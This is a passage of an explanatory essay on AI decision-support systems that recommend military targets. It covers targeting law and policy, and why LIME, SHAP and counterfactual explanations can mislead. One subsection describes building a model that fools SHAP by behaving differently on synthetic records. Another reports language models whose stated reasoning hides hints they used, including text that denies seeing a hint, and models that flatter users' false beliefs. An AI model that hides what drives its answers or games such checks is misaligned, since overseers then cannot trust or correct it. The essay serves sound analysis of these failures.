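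The weakness of this test is that it has no common unit for weighing lives against time, and the attacker does the weighing. A commander who values speed highly enough can make almost any check look unfeasible. But nobody can do the weighing without knowing how often the system is wrong, so the first precaution, as Wolf argues, is to measure its errors. He thinks using the system could amount to an indiscriminate attack if a very large share of its recommendations is wrong and reviewers do not catch the mistakes.

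Wolf reports a different view from Israel. Responding to press accounts of its systems, Israel argued that the software needs no special precautions because staff verify a recommended target in the same way as any other. This is partly right as a statement of law, because a careful later check can catch a bad recommendation. But the argument holds only if staff do the check, and do it as thoroughly as they would have without the recommendation.

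Dorsey and Bo criticise the assumption that decision-support systems are benign because they merely assist a person. They argue that bias, system errors and speed can distort the oversight that is supposed to make these systems safe. They call for more legal attention to such software, which has been largely overlooked in debates about autonomous weapons.

Article 36 of the Protocol already requires states to review new weapons and new means or methods of warfare before using them. Klaudia Klonowska, a legal scholar who works on military AI, has argued that these reviews should include decision-support systems. Choosing targets by score looks much like a method of warfare, even if software that produces a list of names is not obviously a weapon. A review before deployment would also cover the choices of label, feature and threshold, which an officer reviewing one man's file can't change.

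An attack on a lawful target can still be unlawful. Under the rule of proportionality, forces must not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Estimating the harm from an attack on a man's house requires information about who else lives there, which his score of 0.95 does not provide.

### Whether the law demands an explanation

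No article of the Protocol requires a model to be explainable, but some lawyers and officials think existing duties imply such a requirement. In 2021 the ICRC called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The same reasoning could apply to recommendations. An officer who does not know why the system picked the man cannot judge whether the reason was good, and she can hardly verify the conclusion.

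The opposing view is that the law requires the attacker's belief to be reasonable, regardless of how the attacker reached it. Armed forces have always relied on sources whose workings they could not inspect. A dog handler cannot explain how the dog smells explosives, but it is reasonable to trust a dog that has done well in tests. Commanders act on the judgement of experienced analysts who would struggle to put all their reasons into words. A rule that admitted only explainable evidence could oblige a force to use a clear but inaccurate method instead of an opaque but accurate one, and more civilians would die.

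The second view is the stronger reading of the treaty. Article 57 concerns whether the target is lawful, and an explanation of the model is at most a means of finding out. But the comparison with a sniffer dog also shows how much this view demands. Handlers test their dogs repeatedly on hidden samples, and when a dog signals, somebody opens the bag. An officer who relies on an opaque score would need comparable test results from the population she is dealing with, and she would still have to verify the target independently of the score.

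The legal duty to do what is "feasible" could still require explanations, depending on how they affect reviewers in practice. If showing the reasons for a score helps reviewers reject wrong recommendations and takes little time, Wolf's test would make it compulsory. If it makes no difference, or makes reviewers trust bad scores more, the law gives no reason to provide it. Wolf lists the system's understandability, along with time and training, among the things that probably determine whether a person can catch its mistakes. He also doubts that anyone could fully retrace a complex classification, especially under time pressure in military operations.

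Verifying the facts is a separate matter, and the law allows less discretion there. Whatever the model did, the officer must still check the two links, and she can do that without an explanation of the score.

### Official rules on human judgement

The best-known national policy is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires the designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" can be interpreted in many ways. Horowitz (2025) writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that people often cite a Pentagon rule requiring a human in the loop, but that no such rule exists.

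The Department of Defense directive requires that, where appropriate, the relevant staff be able to inspect, audit and explain the technology in a weapon system and the data it uses. Those staff might be engineers and testers, so the requirement does not guarantee that the officer who approves a strike will receive an explanation.

Whether the directive covers a system like the one in the fictional case depends on what counts as part of a weapon. The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one that attacks only targets an operator has selected, and the definition includes functions such as "cuing potential targets to operators", which sounds like recommending them. But the directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", and an intelligence database that sends names to a planning office may well be excluded.

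Even if the directive covered a decision-support system, not much would change. Autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, but semi-autonomous ones are exempt from that review. A system counts as semi-autonomous as long as the operator retains control over selecting the target. The directive doesn't set a minimum time for making that selection or list what the operator must look at, so an officer who approves the man's name in a few seconds may count as having selected him.

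The directive requires AI inside a weapon system to go through realistic testing and comply with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive does not cover the use and testing of AI, which is too broad a claim for weapon systems but closer to the truth for software that only advises.

These provisions come from the January 2023 text, and the wording may have changed since. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The memorandum requires AI for national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but does not list explainability. It keeps commanders accountable for the lawful use of AI.

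Critics and supporters of military AI have both tried to influence the revision. CSIS argues that officials still read the directive as a rule about drones and munitions, and proposes a definition of autonomous weapons that includes software able to select and engage targets without further human intervention. As worded, that definition would still exclude a system that sends its recommendations to a person. But CSIS also writes that the directive should cover any military AI agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which would include the system that recommended the man. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) prefers a more modest update.

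Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warns that a January 2026 Pentagon memo on AI "apparently removed" the requirement that operators of autonomous weapons exercise appropriate human judgement. The directive evidently survived the memo, since the president ordered an update to it five months later.

Congress may settle part of this by statute. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a draft defence bill that a Senate committee finished in June 2026. The bill would require the department to ensure that personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgement. Its provisions could reach further than the directive because they cover military AI as well as autonomous weapons, but they repeat the directive's least definite word, "appropriate".

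Allied policies are no more exact. The Cove, a professional website of the Australian Army, quotes a British rule from 2024 that requires "appropriate human oversight" and a NATO principle that calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". A commander could satisfy either requirement by investigating thoroughly, but might try to satisfy it by just signing off.

International negotiators have concentrated on autonomous weapons, but they have no agreed definition of them (Congressional Research Service, 2026). At UN talks that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The talks take place under a weapons convention that works by consensus, so any one country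 can block a deal, the Associated Press reported.

The negotiators' draft description of an autonomous weapon does not cover the system that recommended the man, because a person still chooses the target. Unless they change that description, a binding accord in 2028 would not apply to the system, and the officer's obligations would still come from the ordinary law of targeting and her own government's policies.

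## How post-hoc explanations work and where they fail

An officer who wants to know why the system recommended the man may receive a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. The most common kind, feature attribution, divides the score among the model's inputs. It might appear as a bar chart with a long bar for link A, the messaging group, and a shorter one for link B, the phone number.

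The simple model described earlier hardly needs such a chart, because its weights already show what each link contributes. A more complex model, such as SKYNET's random forest, can respond to combinations. Suppose the model gives these scores instead:

| Links in the record | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 |
| A only | 0.30 |
| B only | 0.15 |
| Both | 0.95 |

The man still scores 0.95, but the effect of link A now depends on link B. Link A adds 0.25 to a record with no links and 0.80 to a record that already has link B.

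These four rows describe the model completely when there are two links. A table for SKYNET's 80 features would need more than a million billion billion rows, even if each feature could only be yes or no. Explanation methods replace that table with a short summary, and they differ in what they leave out.

### LIME: a simple model fitted near one record

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) builds a simple model that behaves roughly like the complex one for records similar to the man's. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure:

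1. Describe the record as a list of things that are present, such as link A and link B.
2. Make many altered copies of it by removing some of those things at random.
3. Run the complex model on every copy and note the scores.
4. Give more weight to the copies that differ least from the original.
5. Fit a weighted sum to the scores, using only a few inputs so that a person can read it.

The last step looks for the sum with the smallest weighted error:

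Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f(z) is the complex model's score for copy z, g(z) is the simple model's score for it, and π(z) is the weight of that copy. The weights in the simple model are the explanation.

The man's record has only four possible versions. Suppose the original has a weight of 1, the two versions with one link have weights of 0.5 each, and the version with neither has a weight of 0.1. The best fit is a starting score of −0.32, plus 0.69 for link A and 0.54 for link B. That gives the man 0.91, close to his real score, but it gives a person with neither link −0.32, which is not a possible score.

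The explanation is reliable only for records near the man's, and an engineer decides what counts as near by choosing the weights. If all four versions had equal weight, link A would get 0.525 and link B 0.375. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that when a model is highly nonlinear even close to the record, there may be no faithful explanation of this form. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits and showing the user the result.

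In their best example, they used LIME to find a flaw in a whole system, a classifier they had trained to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of messages it had not seen before, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. An engineer could likewise use LIME to find out that a targeting model relies on, say, the code of the intelligence unit that opened the file.

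### SHAP: averaging over every order

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the inputs as the players and the score as the winnings. The share of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

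- **n** is the number of inputs.
- **S** is a set of inputs that does not include i, and |S| is its size. The sum runs over all such sets.
- **v(S)** is the score when only the inputs in S are known.
- The **fraction** is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

In other words, SHAP adds the inputs one at a time, notes how much the score changes when input i arrives, and averages this over every order. With two links there are two orders:

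| Order | Change when A arrives | Change when B arrives |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25 | 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65 |
| B, then A | 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80 | 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.525 | 0.375 |

The two shares and the starting score add up to 0.95. Lundberg and Lee showed that this is the only division that meets three conditions. The shares and the starting score must add up to the model's score, an absent input must get a share of zero, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much as before to every combination of the other inputs.

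These are reasonable conditions for dividing a total fairly, but the officer probably wants to know how much the score would change if a link were wrong. If she finds that the phone company reissued the number and deletes link B, the score falls by 0.65, although link B's share was only 0.375. If she deletes link A instead, it falls by 0.80. The chart also doesn't show the most important fact about this model: neither link alone brings anyone near the threshold. Together the links add 0.55 more than the sum of their separate effects, and SHAP assigns half of that to each.

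### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the record that would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed the idea for automated decisions about people. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, define it as the smallest change v that reverses the decision:

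minimise ‖v‖ subject to c(x) ≠ c(x + v)

Here x is the record, c is the decision and ‖v‖ is the size of the change. Two equally small changes would each reverse the decision to recommend the man. Without link A he scores 0.15, and without link B he scores 0.30, both too low for a recommendation.

This is probably the most useful of the three explanations for someone checking a file, because it identifies records that would overturn the recommendation if they were wrong. But if the software displays only one counterfactual, the officer may check the phone number and never open the messaging group.

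### What a perfect explanation would still leave out

Imagine another man with the same two links. He is a fighter, while the first man is a baker who happened to get a reissued number. Both score 0.95. LIME, SHAP and a counterfactual search would also produce the same explanations for both of them, because these methods use only the model, the record and sometimes a sample of other people's records. None of them can establish:

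- **Whether the records are true.** Someone may have entered the wrong number in the group's member list.
- **Whether they are current.** Link B's share is 0.375 whether the fighter gave up the number last week or six years ago.
- **Whether they are about this man.** If software has merged two people's files, as analysts in effect did before the Takhar strike, the explanation describes the merged file.
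- **Whether the pattern means membership.** If analysts labeled fighters' relatives as members, an accurate explanation shows how the model reproduces that mistake.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) makes the related point that an algorithm represents the world coarsely and incompletely, which limits the terms available for explaining it. The model has no input for why the man joined the group, so no attribution can include his reason.

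All of this holds even if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly reports what produced the score, and many explanations are not. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how reasonable an explanation appears to a reader. Plausibility is a poor guide to faithfulness. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites a 2018 experiment in which explanation methods produced reassuring results for untrained models. One common test of faithfulness removes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the prediction changes.

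### The choice of baseline

A model needs a value for every input, so SHAP cannot leave one out. It has to substitute another value, called the baseline. In the calculation above, the baseline was a person with neither link.

Suppose the engineers instead compare the man with other people in his messaging group, none of whom has the phone number. The starting score is now 0.30. Link A gets zero because everyone in the comparison has it, and link B gets 0.65. The model, the man and his score have not changed, and the arithmetic is correct both times, but the longer bar is now the one for the phone instead of the group.

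*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that data in tables rarely have a neutral reference point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change an attribution. In SKYNET's data, for example, zero outgoing calls was not a neutral reference point, because NSA analysts regarded a phone that received calls but made none as suspicious.

Putting the comparison next to the number is a partial remedy. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) argue in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* that explanations are statistics about a complicated function, and that researchers need to work out how each one relates to questions people have. A caption could read "compared with a person who has neither link, averaged over both orders". This would be accurate, but an officer in a hurry might not know how to use it.

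### Inputs that occur together

Suppose links A and B do record a single fact and always occur together. One model uses only link A and gives a score of 0.95 to anyone who has it. Another does the same with link B. The two models then give every real person the same score.

Interventional SHAP changes one input while leaving the others alone. It gives link A about 0.90 in the first model and zero in the second. Conditional SHAP also accounts for what one input reveals about the rest. Because anyone with link A must also have link B, conditional SHAP gives each link about 0.45 in both models, even though each model uses only one of them.

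Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP conditionally, but their practical shortcut assumes that inputs are independent, which gives the interventional version. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right choice depends on the purpose. For loan applicants who wanted a different decision, the interventional version was better at finding changes that would alter the model's prediction. In a biological study looking for real causes, the conditional version found more of them when the model used few inputs.

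*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes drawbacks of both versions. The conditional version can credit an input that has no effect on the model. This may help someone looking for a proxy, such as a home district that stands in for ethnicity, but the conditional version also requires a further model of how the inputs are related. The interventional version runs the model on combinations of inputs that never occur, such as a man with link A but not link B, and the model's outputs for those combinations may mean very little.

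*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no method can fully avoid this problem. Training on such data may produce a model that relies on link A or an equally accurate one that relies on link B. A faithful ranking must put A first for one model and B first for the other, so it can change whenever engineers retrain the system. A ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of the models. The only way to avoid both outcomes is to declare A and B tied, which means giving up a complete ranking of the inputs. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed this kind of instability.

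A tie between related inputs may be the best answer for a reviewer. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) recommends giving one attribution to a group of related inputs. An officer who sees "phone number and messaging group, together: 0.90" knows to check both, and might also ask whether they are really a single fact.

### Results that change from one run to the next

Calculating SHAP values exactly requires evaluating 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets of the other inputs for each of n inputs, or about 6 × 10²³ sets for each of SKYNET's 80 features. Faster methods exist for some kinds of model, but general-purpose software usually estimates the values from a random sample of other people's records, and the sample can affect the features' ranking.

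Suppose the software draws 100 background records, none with link B. If 15 have link A, the man's attributions are 0.45 for A and 0.42 for B. If 23 have link A, the attributions are 0.40 for A and 0.44 for B. An officer who runs the explanation twice could see a different link ranked first each time.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, tested how often this happens. They kept the trained model and the person the same, ran SHAP five times with different samples of 100 records, and compared every pair of runs. On a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, with one type of neural network, the top feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons. A more sophisticated sampling method reduced that to 32.0%. On two much smaller datasets, with the same type of network, the top feature stayed the same in about 96–97% of runs.

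Explanations generally varied less for predictions above 0.9 or below 0.1 than for those near 0.5, but for several models of the borrowers they varied more. The man's score of 0.95 therefore does not guarantee that the order of the bars is stable.

Some of this instability is harmless. The attributions often changed only slightly, and the order of two links scored 0.45 and 0.42 hardly matters if the officer checks both. The order matters more when a screen shows only the top three of 80 inputs. In one of the paper's examples, two explanations for the same refused borrower shared none of their top three features.

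Making the runs agree does not show which explanation is right. Summarising the background records in clusters gave much steadier results on the borrower data, but in 78–90% of comparisons, the top three features differed from those based on all the records by more than the researchers' threshold. Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP several times and reporting the spread of the results.

### Disagreement between methods, and between models

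Engineers often run several methods, hoping they will agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top features in the same positions. On images, the results depended on how the researchers divided the picture. LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when the inputs were patches of similar pixels, while two other methods had a correlation of 0.001 when the inputs were single pixels.

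The same researchers showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreements between comparable explanations to how each method fills in missing inputs and how it handles the joint effect of several inputs. The man's case shows both, since changing the baseline moved the longer bar, and LIME and SHAP dealt differently with the extra 0.55 that the links add together. *GRANITE* looks for regions of the data in which the methods agree. Agreement would be some reassurance about the model, but it would not show that the phone records are right.

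*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) measured how faithfully LIME and SHAP rank a model's inputs, on a scale where random attributions score about 0 and perfect ones score 1. On Californian house prices, LIME averaged 0.71 and SHAP 0.63. On wine quality, with 11 correlated chemical measurements, the averages fell to 0.31 and 0.29. Both methods also had failure rates of 33% to 70% on a check of whether attributions responded proportionately. So the rankings contain real information about the model, but less when inputs are correlated, as phone contacts, locations and addresses usually are.

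Even a faithful explanation depends on which model the armed force happened to choose. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction about the same case. Across 20 datasets, 76.8% of these pairs differed on at least one of the top three features, and 8.0% shared none. The paper attributes this to real differences between the models. If one model recommends the man because of his messaging group and another recommends him because of his travel, both explanations may be correct, but neither is the single reason to think he is a fighter.

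### Explanations that someone can manipulate

Anyone who wants a favourable explanation can use these gaps to look for one. Krishna and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers fooled LIME and SHAP. One way is to exploit the unrealistic records that these methods create. A contractor could build a model that relies on a man's home district when a record looks real, and on his number of calls when it looks like a mixture of two people's data. Most of the records SHAP generates are mixtures, so its chart would emphasise the calls.

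Günther and colleagues prove that, when two inputs are perfectly correlated, someone can change a model's SHAP values without changing its prediction for any real case, by changing its outputs for input combinations that never occur.

Explanations can mislead even when nobody has built a deceptive model. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* argues that there is no single true explanation to compare a suspicious one with, so a self-interested provider can choose among many defensible ones. A unit explaining a strike to investigators could pick the baseline that makes an awkward input look unimportant. An armed force could limit this by setting the explanation method and baseline before anyone sees the case, and by letting investigators run the model themselves.

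### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2024) contains the best-known theoretical result. The result covers methods that have two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the score and the average score at the baseline. Linearity means that if a model just adds up separate effects, each input gets the attribution it would have had alone. SHAP and integrated gradients, another popular method, have both properties.

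Suppose a model's only input is the number of calls a man makes each day. One man makes 12 calls and scores 0.60, while the average score at the baseline is 0.10. Completeness then requires an attribution of 0.50, the difference between the two scores, whatever the model does near 12. If the score peaks at 10 calls and falls after that, making more calls would lower his score, even though the attribution is large and positive.

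The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. Suppose a user wants to know whether the score rises or falls when one input changes a little, and relies only on the attribution. Then:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the chance that a user's test detects a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the chance that the test correctly reports its absence. Both are calculated for the worst case among the models the user considers possible. The test does only as well as random guessing, so if it always detects the behaviour, it also always raises a false alarm for some model. In the proof, the researchers leave the model's behaviour unchanged near the record and alter it elsewhere to give the attribution any value they like.

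The theorem applies only to models flexible enough to allow such alterations, as neural networks usually are, and to inputs that can vary over a range. It therefore doesn't cover the example of the two yes-or-no links. Attributions can still mislead there, but the four scores are easy to list. Because the theorem describes a worst case and doesn't show what happens with ordinary models, the researchers also ran experiments.

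In one study, researchers trained 10 neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 examples per network, they varied one input at a time to measure how the score changed, then checked whether the attributions would have predicted the change. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and two methods based on the model's local slope sometimes did much better on the tables, but none did well on the images.

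The paper's remedy is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model repeatedly to find out. This can take a lot of computing. For 10 inputs, the researchers calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a small but significant response more than 90% of the time without false alarms, provided the score cannot change too abruptly. The man's case takes only one run, in which link B is deleted and the model returns 0.30.

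### How far newer work restores their usefulness

Günther and colleagues (revised November 2026) call an explanation of a model's prediction informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other records that was possible given the prediction alone. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, because however many SHAP explanations are collected, a deep enough tree can match them all and still give any predictions on a finite set of other records.

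SHAP becomes informative if the trees have a limited depth and the user knows the limit. An armed force could make an explanation more useful by also reporting how complex the model is. Counterfactuals are informative even for complex models if the software guarantees that it has found the nearest one, because every closer record must then get the original decision. Most software only searches for a fairly close one. With yes-or-no inputs, the guarantee can take little computation, since 80 runs are enough to try changing each of 80 inputs once. If none of those changes reverses the decision, the software has to try changing pairs of inputs.

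Being informative is a low standard for an explanation, and the paper describes it as necessary but not sufficient. The paper also says that uninformative explanations can still give engineers useful hints when they explore data or look for bugs. Problems arise when someone treats those hints as findings.

Hatherley and colleagues offer a broader defence of post-hoc explanations against critics such as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who object that a completely faithful explanation would simply be the model, so a simpler one must be wrong somewhere. They reply that scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and that people rely on human experts whose stated reasons may not match how they reached their judgement. They cite an experiment in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its inputs. They also want doctors to be told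 how developers designed and tested a system, which would make an explanation of a single result more meaningful.

This is a good answer to the demand that an explanation reproduce every step of a model, but it does not excuse an explanation that is wrong about what the user wants to know, such as how the score would change without link B. Errors are also easier to catch in medicine, since a doctor can examine the patient, order another test and see how the treatment goes. Experiments have given mixed results on whether explanations lead to better decisions.

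### Reasons that a language model writes

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can produce a justification in ordinary sentences. The SKYNET slides describe only models that scored phone records, but suppose an analyst gives the man's file to a language model and asks whether he is a fighter. The response might be that he is, because he "belongs to a group used by known fighters and operates a phone passed to him by one of them".

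The file does not show that anyone passed him the phone, and the officer can catch this error about the man by comparing the text with the record. It is harder to find out whether the stated reasons contributed to the answer. If a random forest produced the score and the language model only wrote the explanation, the text cannot describe how the forest reached 0.95 unless the language model received that information.

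When the language model makes the recommendation itself, the stated reasons may still be unreliable. It produces text in small pieces, each based on the text before it. If someone asks for its reasons after it has answered, it generates a passage that fits the question and the answer. Nothing ensures that this passage describes the computation that produced the answer.

Many models now write out their reasoning before answering, a practice called chain of thought. This is more promising than a post-hoc explanation, since the answer can depend on the written steps. But the model still has access to the prompt when it answers. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes to an answer, one from the prompt through the written reasoning and one directly from the prompt. If the answer comes by the direct route, the reasoning may look sensible and even match the answer without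 having produced it.

Researchers often test whether a model's stated reasoning includes what influenced its answer by adding a hint to the question, such as a remark that suggests one answer. If the hint changes the model's answer but the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning is incomplete. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" and used the hint anyway.

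The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) reports that when researchers reordered multiple-choice options, models changed their answers and gave logical-sounding reasons that did not mention the order. In other cases, a model made a mistake in its written steps and corrected it without changing the text. Models also agreed with a user's false belief and produced plausible arguments for it, even when they had the correct information.

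Some results are more encouraging. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three models trained to reason were substantially more faithful than models without that training, although the comparison used only one multiple-choice test and only hints about what the user believed. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that stated reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task well. But it also cites evidence that reasoning can be "performative", meaning that the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer.

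This suggests that a model's written reasoning may reflect how it reached its answer more faithfully for a long calculation, such as reconciling hundreds of phone locations with a timetable of attacks, than for a judgement about a short file. The man's file has two links, so a model could probably reach an answer without writing anything down. Its stated reasons are therefore weak evidence of what produced the answer.

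An armed force could run the hint test on its own system by submitting the same file with and without a line such as "the battalion commander believes this man is a courier". If the line often changes the recommendation and the stated reasons rarely mention it, officers should not treat those reasons as complete. The test covers only that kind of influence, so even if the commander's opinion doesn't affect the recommendation, the man's name or the order of the documents might.

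Another test changes the reasoning itself. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserts errors into a model's written steps and checks whether the rest of the answer follows them. If someone replaces "he uses a fighter's old number" with "he has no connection to any fighter's number" and the model still reaches the same conclusion, the conclusion probably didn't rest on that step.

A system can also be designed so that its written steps produce the answer. *Lie to Me* describes a method in which a language model translates a question into a short computer program, which is then run to get the answer. An officer could then read the rule that led to the recommendation, for example that the man uses a phone number on a list of fighters' numbers, but she would still have to find out how old the list is.

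## Whether simpler models or tested accuracy could replace explanation

An armed force that distrusts post-hoc explanations can instead use a model simple enough for an officer to read in full, or test an opaque model so thoroughly that nobody needs to know how it works.

### A model that people can read

Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should restrict a model's form from the start so that people can follow it. One of her examples is COMPAS, commercial software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 facts, but a model with three rules was about as accurate on data from one Florida county. The simpler model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and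 for anyone with more than three earlier offences.

A computer found those rules by minimising this sum:

share of training examples misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the program keeps a rule only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

Models that need fewer facts also give staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If staff enter 1% of facts wrongly, about 73% of files with 130 entries contain at least one error, compared with 5% of files with five entries.

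### A points table for the fictional case

Suppose a developer fits a table like this to the analysts' labelled records:

| Fact on record | Points |
|---|---|
| Link A: belongs to a messaging group with known fighters | 2 |
| Link B: uses a phone number that a fighter once used | 2 |
| Changed phone or SIM card three times in a year | 1 |
| Lives at an address linked to a fighter | 1 |

| Total points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or 6 |
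|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.95 | above 0.98 |

The man has links A and B, so he gets four points and a score of 0.95. The officer doesn't need LIME or SHAP to see why. If she learns that the phone company reissued the number, she crosses out two points and his score drops to 0.50, below the threshold of 0.90.

She can also see what the table leaves out. No fact in it can lower anyone's score, so if she knows that the man works nights at a bakery, she has to weigh that herself. Rudin makes the same point about COMPAS, which ignores how serious the current crime is, and suspects that many judges don't know this.

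The greatest benefit may come before the system identifies anyone, when a lawyer could read the table and check who else would reach four points. For example, a fighter's teenage brother would reach four points if he lives at home, belongs to the family messaging group and keeps breaking his phone. The lawyer might also notice that no row describes anything a person has done to help someone fight.

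But the table could look just as sensible if its points came from bad labels, for example if analysts had labelled fighters' relatives "member". The table also has no place for the date when the number changed hands or the purpose of the messaging group. Rudin mentions a scoring system from 1928 that anyone could read but that was still prejudiced. It predicted whether criminals would violate parole and gave points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant".

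A readable table might also help the enemy evade detection. Writing about civilian settings, Rudin argues that people can game a score only if it was badly designed, since improving a good credit score should mean becoming more creditworthy. That argument doesn't work for a table of proxies, because a fighter could leave the messaging group, buy a new SIM card and go on fighting. An armed force could still show the table to its own reviewers and lawyers while keeping it from the enemy.

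### Whether readable models are less accurate

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for structured data, meaning tables of meaningful facts rather than images or sound. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and being able to read the results and correct the data made more difference. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, also found no strict trade-off for tabular data.

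A large recent comparison supports them. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) used ten models to identify which of 442,067 Americans had ever had a heart attack. It measured how often each model ranked a random person who had had a heart attack above a random person who had not. An explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each fact and for some pairs of facts, scored 0.843, compared with 0.844 for the best opaque model.

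Other datasets give less comfort. *XNNTab* compares XGBoost, an opaque collection of decision trees, with logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts much as a points table does. On a scale where 1 is perfect, *XNNTab* (2025) reports these results for four of its datasets:

| Dataset | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| AD | 0.782 | 0.815 |
| CR | 0.701 | 0.716 |
| CO | 0.476 | 0.942 |
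| GE | 0.224 | 0.638 |

On the last dataset, a neural network that the paper classes as fully interpretable scored 0.634, so most of the drop in score came from the simple additive form. But such a network is much harder to check at a desk than a four-row table of points.

Opaque models also fill the top places on the *TabArena* (2025) leaderboard for predictions from tables. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version with 99 entries, where large pretrained networks compete for the lead. The ranking uses Elo ratings, as in chess, which reflect how often one method beats another but not by how much, so a model that always won by a thousandth would rank far above its rival.

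None of these comparisons used targeting data, and results elsewhere are a poor guide to which method to choose. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested readable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines had a slight lead in yes-or-no classification, but a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would do best on it. An armed force would have to build several models and compare them.

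Rudin proposes making that compulsory. Under her stricter rule, nobody could use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable one existed. Under the weaker rule, anyone introducing an opaque model would have to report how accurate readable methods were on the same task. The weaker rule would suit military buyers, who could then see whether the opaque model was more accurate, and by how much. Suppose 80% of an opaque model's recommendations are correct, compared with 76% for a points table. In 1,000 recommendations, the opaque model makes 40 fewer mistakes. The table would still be safer if its reviewers, who could read it, caught over 40 more mistakes than reviewers of the opaque model did.

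### The case for relying on tests

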